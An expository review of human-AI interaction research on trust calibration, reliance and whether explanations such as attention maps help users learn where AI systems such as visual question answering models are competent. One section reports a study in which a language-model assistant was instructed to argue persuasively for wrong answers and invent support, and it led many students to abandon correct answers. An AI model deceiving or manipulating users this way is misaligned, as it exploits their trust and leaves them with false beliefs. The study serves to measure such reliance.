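# Do explanations help people learn where an AI system is competent?

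## What it means to know where an AI system is competent

An AI system can do one part of a job very well and another part badly, so the people who work with it have to decide each time whether to use what it produces. Researchers in human-computer interaction have run experiments on how people come to believe that a system is good at some things and poor at others. Many of these experiments also test explanations, which appear with an answer and are meant to tell the user why the system gave it. The hope is that people who see these reasons will learn the system's strengths and weaknesses more quickly.

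OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own coding agents, AI programs that carry out long computing jobs by themselves, finish research work without human help. Between 1 August and 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that consisted of monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that consisted of writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. For all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the October estimate was 46%. These figures are not directly comparable because the periods and task lengths differ, but a researcher who knew only the 46% would probably expect too little of an agent monitoring a training run and far too much of one writing serving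 code.

That 46% was up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that either stronger models or better choices about what to delegate could explain the rise, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

People often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI that fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things people find hard. This unevenness does little harm when everyone knows what the system can and can't do. Anthis and colleagues point out that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, and people use it without hesitation. With newer systems, people often see how the system does on one task but can't reliably predict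 how it will do on a different one.

A subdomain is a recognisable part of a task on which someone can measure a system's accuracy separately, such as counting questions within the larger task of answering questions about images. Competence is how often the system is right on a given kind of case. A mental model is a person's working beliefs about what the system can do and when it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a simple formal version, a function m: x → {T, F} that marks every input x as one the person does or does not trust the AI to solve. People see a limited number of cases and have limited memories, so in practice they need beliefs about kinds of input rather than individual inputs, and subdomains are a natural way to group them.

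### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, Lee and See distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which in this setting means whether a person follows the system's advice or overrides it. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine but doesn't guarantee that they will, since a person may trust it and still have no time to switch it on.

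Following advice that is wrong is overreliance. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, and Lee and See's example is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. More trust is therefore no improvement in itself, a point that Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, press against studies that count a rise in trust as a success. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

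Lee and See describe well-placed trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the overall match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right half the time almost as much as one that is right nine times in ten has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or to a particular moment or situation (temporal specificity). A person whose trust has low functional specificity trusts the whole system to the same degree.

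Learning where an AI system is competent is a matter of functional specificity, though the concept does not fit perfectly. Lee and See write about functions and modes of automation, and a pilot can look up which mode the autopilot is in. A system that answers questions about images has no separate mode for counting. It takes questions about number and colour through the same interface and answers them in the same confident form, so the user has to recognise what kind of question each one is and remember how well the system does on that kind.

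### Why trusting the average correctly can be worth nothing

Suppose an AI system advises a person on two equally common types of case. The system is right on 90% of type A cases and 50% of type B cases. The person, working alone, would be right on 70% of each type.

| What the person does | Type A | Type B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Never follows the AI | 70% | 70% | 70% |
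| Follows it on type A only | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Follows it on type B only | 70% | 50% | 60% |

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on half of the cases and 50% of the time on the other half, which makes it right 70% of the time overall. For a person who is also right 70% of the time, knowing the AI's overall accuracy doesn't help them choose between its answer and their own. To benefit from the AI, they need to know which cases it is more accurate on.

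Mixed behaviour gives the same result. Let *a* be the share of type A cases on which the person follows the AI and *b* the share of type B cases, and suppose that within each type the person cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Following instead of deciding alone adds 20 percentage points on a type A case and costs 20 on a type B case, and each type makes up half of the total, so

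overall accuracy = 70% + 10 × (*a* − *b*) percentage points.

The formula no longer includes total reliance. Anything that makes the person follow the AI more often by the same amount on both types therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, even if it makes the AI seem more impressive. This result depends on the AI and the person being equally accurate on average. More reliance across the board would help somewhat if the AI were better on average and hurt if it were worse.

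The person's own ability matters too. Someone who is right on 95% of both types should ignore this AI, and someone who is right on 40% of both should always follow it, so neither benefits from knowing that the AI's accuracy differs between A and B. This knowledge helps only when the person's accuracy lies between the AI's best and worst, or when the person's accuracy also differs between the types. For this reason, *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compares the AI's likelihood of being right on a case with the person's, and treats the AI's confidence alone as insufficient.

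When people rely on an AI selectively, the team's results depend on the AI's accuracy only in cases where they are likely to accept its advice. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) bases a method for training AI systems on this idea. If the AI in the example were replaced with one that scores 92% on type A and 40% on type B, the AI's average accuracy would fall from 70% to 66%, but a person who follows it only on type A would get 81% instead of 80%.

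### Explanations, plausible and faithful

For images, the explanations in these experiments are usually heat-maps that colour the parts of the picture that supposedly influenced the answer. Many systems for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image, assign weights to regions of the image as they compute an answer, and an attention map displays those weights. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) had users rank question types with or without such maps. For one of their two systems, they averaged twelve sets of weights into a seven-by-seven grid. A saliency map shows an estimate of how strongly each part of the input influences the output. Ventura and colleagues put one next to each AI verdict on an image of a skin lesion, together with a score for how dependable the verdict was.

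When the input is text, a system can highlight the words that most influenced its output. A system can also give its reason in a sentence or two of ordinary language. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) had participants rate separate abilities of visual question answering (VQA) systems. Some of the models produced the answer and the reason as one string of text ("the answer is … because …"), while another predicted the answer first and then generated a reason for it. Developers mostly train such models on explanations written by people, so the output resembles what a person would say, regardless of the computation that produced it.

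Each of these explanations is about one answer, so the user has to work out what they show about a subdomain, which is a whole class of answers. To learn from a row of coloured-in pictures that the system cannot count, a user must see that some of them look wrong, notice that most of those came with counting questions, and remember this when the next counting question arrives. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) observe that experimental procedures tacitly leave users to explain the system to themselves.

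An explanation can also be convincing and untrue. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that argues convincingly for the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

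Attention maps may not be safe from this either, even though the weights are a step in computing the answer. Alipour and colleagues call their maps causal explanations for that reason. Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept the argument as it stands, because they think any claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs checking, and they cite several studies that cast doubt on attention in particular. One possible check is erasure, which involves deleting the parts of the input that the map marks as most relevant and seeing whether the answer changes.

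However, an explanation may not need to be faithful to help someone learn where a system is competent. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights reflect nothing about how the system reached its answer, but users would still do better with them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. In the two-type example, a person who learned to follow the AI only when the highlights looked sensible would reach 91%, assuming they are still right on 70% of the cases the AI gets wrong. That is higher than the 80% they could reach by knowing the two types, because the highlights also reveal the AI's occasional errors on type A.

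Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better user performance is no evidence of faithfulness. By the same reasoning, a perfectly faithful explanation may not help users, because they need explanations that look different when the system is right than when it is wrong. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) describes a similar case in visual question answering (VQA). People who saw an image, a question and an attention map predicted whether the system would answer correctly, for a bonus that rose with their accuracy. They were right 56.87% of the time, compared with 57.18% for people who saw no map and 50% for guessing. They took a map that covered the relevant part of the picture as a sign of a correct answer, but the system could produce such a map and still answer wrongly.

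The faithfulness of explanations may also vary by subdomain. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and regions of the input, rather than judge it simply faithful or unfaithful. A heat-map might be trustworthy on one kind of question and much less so on another, so users would have to learn where to trust the explanations as well as where the system is competent.

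### How to find out what people believe

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have to choose something to record. Alipour and colleagues had users rank question types by how well the system had handled them, then computed the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by the system's actual accuracy. This directly compares subdomains but doesn't record how accurate users think the system is on each one. Suppose two people both rank type A above type B in the example. One thinks the AI is right on 90% of type A and 50% of type B, follows it only on type A, and gets 80% right overall. The other thinks it is right on 95% and 80%, so they always follow it because they believe it is more accurate than their own 70% on both types, and they get 70% right. Both have a perfect ranking score. Rankings also omit the size of the gaps, so swapping two neighbouring types lowers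 an ordinary rank correlation by the same amount whether their accuracies are one point apart or thirty.

Sieker and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that a system correctly identifies colours, shapes and materials and understands the scene. These ratings record a level of some sort, but nobody knows what accuracy a 4 stands for. Researchers can use them to show that one group thinks better of a system than another, or that people rate colour below shape. They would need more information to show that a 4 is too generous for a system that is right 80% of the time.

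A general impression can also affect ratings. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and participants could hardly tell the three apart. This is only a reason to suspect such an effect, because colour and shape are easier to separate than trust and trustworthiness. A single rating of trust in the whole system, which Ventura and colleagues criticise as too detached from performance on actual cases, cannot show functional specificity because it does not separate one function from another.

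The rate at which people rely on the AI for each kind of case is the measure closest to what matters in the worked example, where these rates are *a* and *b*. An experimenter records how often people follow the AI on counting questions and on colour questions, and compares both rates with its accuracy. But reliance also depends on factors besides beliefs about the AI, and Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among them. A user who overrides the AI on counting questions may think that it counts badly, or may just be sure of their own count. Agreement is also ambiguous unless the experimenter collects an answer before showing the AI's advice, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. Interviews afterwards can help explain people's choices, and Mueller and colleagues recommend combining them with tasks in which people predict what the AI will conclude.

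Anthis and colleagues instead measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool that draws diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Participants named the most they would pay for a given task, and the computer drew a random price. If their bid was high enough, they used the tool at the drawn price. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, so a bid of 25 cents from someone indifferent to risk implies a belief that the tool will succeed about half the time. This method gives an interpretable number for every task and doesn't depend on whether the person could draw the diagram unaided. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so a low bid might reflect doubt about the tool's ability to draw that kind of diagram or about their own ability to describe it.

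## How people infer competence when no explanation is given

When people see an AI system get something right or wrong, they guess how it will do on something else, whether or not it explains its answers. An explanation is useful only if it makes those guesses more accurate, so it helps to know how accurate they are without one.

### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people judge from a model's answer to one question how it will do on another. A person starts with a belief b(x | f), the probability they give to model f answering question x correctly. They then see how f answers a different question, x′, and form a new belief, b(x | x′, f). The difference between the two beliefs shows how much the person generalised from x′ to x.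 Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may well expect it to handle elementary maths but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

Vafa and colleagues asked people on the survey site Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them a model's response to another question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects ranging from law and mathematics to reasoning puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change it and showed respondents more of those. They collected 18,972 examples of people's estimates before and after seeing a response.

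BERT predicted fairly well whether people's beliefs would change, with an AUC of 0.81 on 492 held-out question pairs. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair that changed beliefs above a random pair that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.) A predictor that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised the score to 0.69. So people seem to generalise within tasks, but the content of the questions matters as well. The 0.81 probably overstates how well BERT predicts changes in general, because the researchers drew the test pairs from the two extremes of its earlier predictions, where pairs are easiest to tell apart.

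A model's failures seem to change people's views of it more often than its successes do. Across 10,000 random pairs, the chance of a change predicted by BERT averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people are unlikely to change their view of a model's ability in chemistry after it correctly answers a basic question about colour, but they are more likely to if it gets that question wrong.

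### Why a better model can do worse

A standard benchmark fixes the questions in advance, so a model that answers more of them correctly always scores higher. When people decide what to ask, the model's accuracy in use is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h(x | f) is the share of people's questions to model f that are question x. The model now affects the result twice, through its answers and through the questions people choose to give it.

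Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both get all arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user of the first model correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, and uses it only for that. A user of the second sees it handle some mathematics, assumes it can do all of it, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model is right 100% of the time in use and the second 67%, although the second can do everything the first can. The second user gets more right answers in total, but also gets one wrong answer for every extra right one, so they are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

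The paper also proves a general version. If one model correctly answers everything another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, the weaker model will do better under some pattern of human use. The proof doesn't show whether people actually use models this way, so the researchers compared eight models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. A model scores higher when people are predicted to believe the answers it gets right and doubt the ones it gets wrong. Doubt gets more weight for users who need to be surer before they use a model. For users who need to be 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. For users who need to be 99% sure, it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392.

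Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. The evidence is weak because the gap at 99% is only about one point, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs. At that setting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. A score near 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that people would give any of the eight models roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering a question it will get wrong. A more modest reading is that people can infer very little from one observed answer about where any of these models will go wrong.

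### Judging AI by what people find hard

One source of these errors is that people know which tasks are hard for humans and assume the same order holds for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this projection. In their lab experiments, people treated a failure on a task that humans find easy, or a success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence of the AI's overall ability. They also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those that did not resemble what a person might expect to hear reduced trust more, and made people less willing to use the AI again, than those that did.

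Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple tasks to hurt people's view of an AI tool more than failures on complex ones, but mostly didn't find this. Each of 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid to use it. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Failures on simple diagrams did do more to lower people's general opinion of how useful AI is to them.

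People bid less after seeing more failures, but the drop was smaller than it would have been if they had taken the demonstrations at face value. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. With a reward of 50 cents, the corresponding success rates of 90%, 70% and 50% are worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to someone who is indifferent to risk and confident of writing good instructions. Because the averages pool bids on simple and complex diagrams, they don't show whether people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams became warier of simple diagrams in particular, as learning by subdomain would require.

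### One general ability or several

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues tested this more directly in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AI systems that matched the other people's accuracy on each topic, so any difference in how participants judged the two came from their expectations.

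Participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3 points out of 12, but expected another person to beat them by only 0.8. Those who saw the true scores adjusted their estimates within the first four to six sets and changed them little afterwards. They also learned something about the AI's ability on individual topics, since a statistical model with a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted participants' later estimates better than a model with a single ability.

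Participants expected the AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than another person's. In the groups with a weak AI, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics after the first round, even though they had been underestimating the AI on maths and video games. Even after four rounds, each showing the AI's true score on every topic, their estimates were still too close to its overall average, so they underestimated it on its strong topics and overestimated it on its weak ones.

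Estimates that are too close to the AI's average accuracy can still lead to good decisions. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time on one type of case and 50% on the other. Suppose people estimate 80% and 60% instead. Someone who is right 70% of the time would still follow the AI only on the first type, where it is more accurate than they are. Someone who is right 85% of the time would never follow it, and would miss the benefit of its higher accuracy on the first type.

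### Error patterns that people can learn

Some patterns of error are easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call such a pattern an error boundary, a function that marks for every input whether the AI's output is correct. They studied how people learn one with a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours go by, and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to treat each as defective. The player either accepts the recommendation or presses a "compute" button that supplies the right answer. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong, while computing earns nothing, so accepting makes money on average only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. The rule for what counts as defective is random, so players can't learn to do the job themselves and can earn money only by learning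 when Marvin fails.

An error boundary is parsimonious if it can be described briefly. "Marvin fails on red squares" is one condition with two parts, color and shape. "Marvin fails on red squares and on small circles" has two such conditions, so it is less parsimonious. Players earned less when the boundary had two conditions instead of one. They also generally earned less when objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

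A boundary is non-stochastic if it cleanly separates failures from successes, for example if Marvin fails on every small circle and on nothing else. Bansal and colleagues tested two kinds of stochastic boundary. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside the failure region and on none outside it, the share of players who made the best choice still rose over time and reached 100%. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside, that share stayed near 50%. Noise on both sides makes the pattern harder to see, but it also reduces the reward for finding it, because accepting Marvin's advice outside the region then earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4.

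One player learned in stages that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override him on small red circles but kept accepting his advice on small blue ones. After more losses, they began to override him on the blue ones too, but then made another mistake on a red one. From then on, they treated all small circles alike and played without mistakes. The player needed about 45 rounds to learn this, even though the subdomain was about as simple as it could be and each round gave immediate feedback.

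These conditions favour learning, and the analysis further improves how the results look. The researchers dropped the bottom quarter of participants by performance to remove careless ones, but this would also have removed people who tried and failed to find the pattern.

### The Stall Catchers study

Outside a game, an AI's errors may follow a pattern that depends on something the user cannot see directly. In Stall Catchers, an online project for Alzheimer's research, volunteers watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and label each vessel as flowing or stalled. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, 2022) gave 58 of these volunteers a simulated assistant that was right on 75% of clips. Its errors were evenly spread for a third of the volunteers, while for the rest it was right on 95% of one kind of vessel and 55% of the other.

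Participants worked through 40 clips with the assistant and saw the right answer after each one, then did another 40 without seeing the answers. Afterwards the researchers asked them where the assistant had made more errors.

| Right on stalled vessels | Right on flowing vessels | Users who said "more errors on stalled" | Users who said "equal" | Users who said "more errors on flowing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
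| 75% | 75% | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 55% | 95% | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 95% | 55% | 1 | 10 | 5 |

In all three groups, a little under two-thirds said the assistant made as many errors on one kind of vessel as on the other. Of the 33 people who answered the question and whose assistant was worse on one kind, nine identified which kind, although the difference was large. In each set of 40 clips, their assistant got nine wrong on one kind and one wrong on the other.

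Users of this system can't tell whether a vessel is stalled until they have solved the clip, so they can't recognise "stalled vessels" as a subdomain beforehand. They can see only the assistant's recommendation. An assistant that catches 95% of stalls and raises many false alarms is right on 11 of the 12 clips it labels "flowing" (92%), but on only 19 of the 28 it labels "stalled" (68%), so the "stalled" labels are the ones to double-check. This gap is smaller than the one in the table, and users have to work it out from the assistant's labels.

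Even so, people with this assistant handled its errors best. They followed about a third of its wrong recommendations, compared with about half for people whose assistant tended to miss stalls. This is probably because volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels (75% right without help) than stalled ones (57%), so they could tell when a "stalled" label was false. Nineteen of them said they consulted the assistant when they were unsure. Among volunteers of middling skill, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with this assistant and did not rise significantly with the other two, but the group that improved had only eight people.

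These volunteers chose as if they had learned where the assistant was weak, but their questionnaire answers suggest that most had not.

### What happens without the right answers

Some participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) could not check the AI against the truth, whereas players in the assembly-line game and volunteers in the Stall Catchers study could do so for a while. People first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant based on a large language model. On the first four, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

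In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation with the assistant. On the fifth question, the assistant persuaded 95% of those for whom it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% of those for whom it had been right on half of them, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong on all four. A second experiment, with 128 students, was identical except that nobody learned the right answers. The assistant then persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the three groups, so it was about equally persuasive whether its earlier answers had been right or wrong.

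Participants in those experiments had little confidence in their answers to the fifth question, which may have made them easy to persuade. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among those who talked with it, the share who gave up their correct answer was as follows.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
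|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant. Among students who got a one-line hint from the assistant instead of a conversation, the pattern was similar but the percentages were lower: 25% and 6% with the right answers, and 19% and 16% without.

During the first four conversations, participants without feedback resisted false claims more than true ones. In the second experiment, they also later rated the assistant that had always been right as incorrect less often than the others. But they did not act on this when answering the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. If so, the human generalization function fails at an early step, because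 people who never decide whether an answer was wrong have no failure to generalise from.

The assistants in this study were trying to persuade participants and were allowed to make things up, so an ordinary system's unintended mistakes may be easier to detect. Participants also earned nothing for being right and had only five conversations. But what they had to learn was very simple, because the assistant was equally reliable on every topic and they needed only a single belief about it. Even learning that depended on someone telling them the right answers.

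Learning how accurate a system is in each subdomain takes more feedback. If one question in ten is about counting, a user has to check about 40 answers to see four that involve counting, and Jones's participants had only four answers to judge from. Feedback from other parts of the task can also mislead. In the third experiment, the people most likely to give up a correct answer were those who had learned, accurately, that the assistant had been right four times out of four. A user who has found a system's answers about colour to be good could be misled in the same way on the first counting question.

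## Attention maps and the ranking of question types

People who use a visual question answering system can often check an answer by looking at the picture, so they get feedback that the students in Jones's second experiment lacked. They still have to work out from many right and wrong answers which kinds of question the system handles well. Alipour and colleagues tested whether attention maps help people do this. Of the studies that favour explanations, theirs is the most direct test. Earlier studies mostly measured whether people could predict if a system would get a particular question right.

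### Predicting whether a system will be right

In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues told 88 online workers only that an AI had learned to answer questions about images. The workers then saw images with questions and guessed whether the AI would answer correctly. They expected it to succeed 75% of the time, but it succeeded 62% of the time. They also expected it to do well on questions with numerical answers, although it could not count and often answered "2" to "how many" questions.

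The researchers then tried to teach people how the system behaves. Each participant saw one question, such as "How many people are there?", paired with 100 images. During the first 50, some participants learned after each guess whether the system had been right. On the last 50, when nobody got feedback, those participants predicted its successes and failures with 76% accuracy, compared with 63% for the others. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) describe an expanded version with 280 participants, which also tested attention maps, another heat-map called Grad-CAM, and a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers. None of these made a significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't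 there.

Each participant saw only one question, so these experiments could not show whether people learned that the system was better at colours than at counting. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) used a much wider range of questions but left out counting and yes-or-no questions. Its 90 participants predicted whether a system would be right, then saw the system's answers and the correct one. The explanations included heat-maps, boxes around objects and written descriptions. They significantly improved predictions only when the system was wrong, and in those cases people who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted less accurately.

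Other results are just as mixed. In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), people guessed better with explanations than without, but some of those explanations were written reasons, which may have hinted at the system's hidden answer. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. In the five studies where people predicted whether an AI would be right, the maps helped in two, did not help in two, and helped only with the AI's wrong answers in one.

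### Two models with the same weak spot

For the ranking study, Alipour and colleagues used two models, SVQA and SOBERT. SVQA divides an image into a 14-by-14 grid, converts each cell and the question into numbers, and uses these to compute a weight for every cell. It then chooses an answer from 3,000 candidates, drawing mainly on the cells with high weights. Its attention map shows a processed version of those weights as colours on the image.

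SOBERT uses a coarser seven-by-seven grid, along with a detector that picks out objects in the picture. A network with BERT's design takes in the question's words, the grid cells and the objects together, and weighs each against all the others. It does this twelve times in parallel, and the attention map is the average of the twelve results for the grid. SOBERT's maps look smooth and tend to cover whole objects, whereas SVQA's are more scattered.

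The researchers sorted questions into four types: action (what is happening), attribute (properties such as colour), object (what something is) and count (how many there are).

| Model | Action | Attribute | Object | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVQA | 81% | 71% | 64% | 46% |
| SOBERT | 88% | 87% | 72% | 60% |

SOBERT was more accurate than SVQA on every question type, but the types ranked in the same order of accuracy for both models. In one example from Alipour and colleagues, SVQA answered "1" when asked how many zebras there were, and SOBERT answered "2".

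General-purpose models that take in images and text and write their answers freely have replaced systems like SVQA and SOBERT, which pick each answer from a fixed list. SVQA follows a leading design from 2017, and SOBERT's list has 3,129 candidates. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024), early systems provided only heat-maps as explanations, which were easy to produce, while later ones also gave written reasons. The favourable result for maps may not carry over to written reasons, for which Sieker and colleagues found the opposite.

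### The ranking experiment

Forty people who knew little about AI took part in person, ten in each of four groups. Two groups worked with SVQA and two with SOBERT, and one group for each model saw attention maps. Everyone completed 100 trials in 25 blocks, each with one question of each type in random order.

On every trial, all participants saw the image and the question, followed by the system's top five answers, their probabilities and an overall confidence value, so even the groups without maps had a good deal of information about how sure the system was. The other groups saw the map before the answers and rated how much it helped them understand the system's performance. After each block, participants ranked its four trials by how well the system seemed to have handled them. The researchers correlated these rankings with the true order of the system's accuracy on the four question types.

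| Model | Attention maps | Final correlation | Fastest gain per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVQA | No | 0.757 | 0.011 |
| SVQA | Yes | 0.805 | 0.077 |
| SOBERT | No | 0.611 | 0.025 |
| SOBERT | Yes | 0.921 | 0.047 |

The difference between the groups with and without maps was significant for SOBERT (p = 3.7 × 10⁻⁸) but not for SVQA at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07), although Alipour and colleagues report a significant improvement for both models.

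The last column of the table comes from a learning curve that the researchers fitted to each group's results:

c = α·exp(−βb) + δ

Here c is the correlation after b blocks, δ is the level the curve approaches, and β sets how quickly it gets there. The value at b = 0 is α + δ, so α is negative when people improve. The curve is steepest at the start and then flattens. With maps, people learned SVQA's order quickly at first, but their curve levelled off at 0.808.

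For SOBERT with maps, the fitted δ was 1.0, a perfect ranking. However, the researchers penalised any fit with δ above 1, the highest possible correlation, and this curve was right at that limit. The fit suggests that the group was still improving after 25 blocks, but it is weak evidence that they would eventually have ranked the types perfectly.

### What a correlation of 0.8 means

With only four question types, a small mistake makes a large difference to the correlation. The usual measure for comparing two rankings is Spearman's coefficient:

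ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. For four items, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10. Suppose someone puts action and attribute in the right places but swaps object and count. Those two items are each off by one place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. Swapping the top two items and also the bottom two gives ρ = 0.6. For random rankings, ρ averages zero.

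Alipour and colleagues do not say which coefficient they used, and neither does Alipour (2022) in *Attention-based and Causal Explanations in Computer Vision*, a dissertation that reprints the study. It was most likely Spearman's, because they compared two rankings. The ordinary correlation would give the same number if both rankings were complete and had no ties. Kendall's coefficient, another common choice, would give 0.67 instead of 0.8 if one pair of neighbours were swapped.

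If the final figures are averages of individual Spearman scores, the gain of 0.048 with maps for SVQA amounts to one fewer swap of neighbouring question types in about every four rankings. The gain of 0.31 for SOBERT amounts to about one and a half fewer swaps per ranking. A group would score roughly 0.921 if six rankings in ten were perfect and the other four each had one swap. If the researchers instead averaged the participants' rankings before computing the correlation, individual mistakes would partly cancel out, and the scores would overstate people's accuracy.

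Rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps between question types. For SOBERT, swapping action and attribute questions, which are less than two percentage points apart, lowers the correlation by 0.2, as does swapping object and count questions, which are almost twelve points apart.

Another difficulty is that participants ranked the four trials they had just seen, while the researchers scored those rankings against the system's accuracy over thousands of questions. If the system counted correctly but got the action wrong in a block, an attentive participant should rank counting above action, which would be scored as wrong. If the trials were a fair sample of the system's work, someone who ranked each block's trials purely by which answers were right, breaking ties at random, would have an average Spearman score of only about 0.2 for either model.

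All four groups did much better than that, so they must have used something else as well. They may have remembered earlier blocks, looked at the probabilities on the screen, or relied on a general sense of which questions are hard. People without maps did worse with SOBERT than with SVQA, even though SOBERT was the better model, possibly because they had fewer mistakes to learn from. On the same assumption, SOBERT would get all four answers right in about a third of blocks, compared with a sixth for SVQA.

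### How much credit the maps deserve

With only ten people per group, a couple of unusually careful or careless participants could noticeably shift a group's average. The tiny p-value for SOBERT does not remove this concern, because the paper does not say what the test counted as one observation. If the test used one final score per person, the scores within each group would have had to be remarkably similar, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. It seems more likely that the test treated many rankings by the same people, or the averages of successive blocks, as separate observations. Those observations are not independent, so the p-value would overstate the strength of the evidence.

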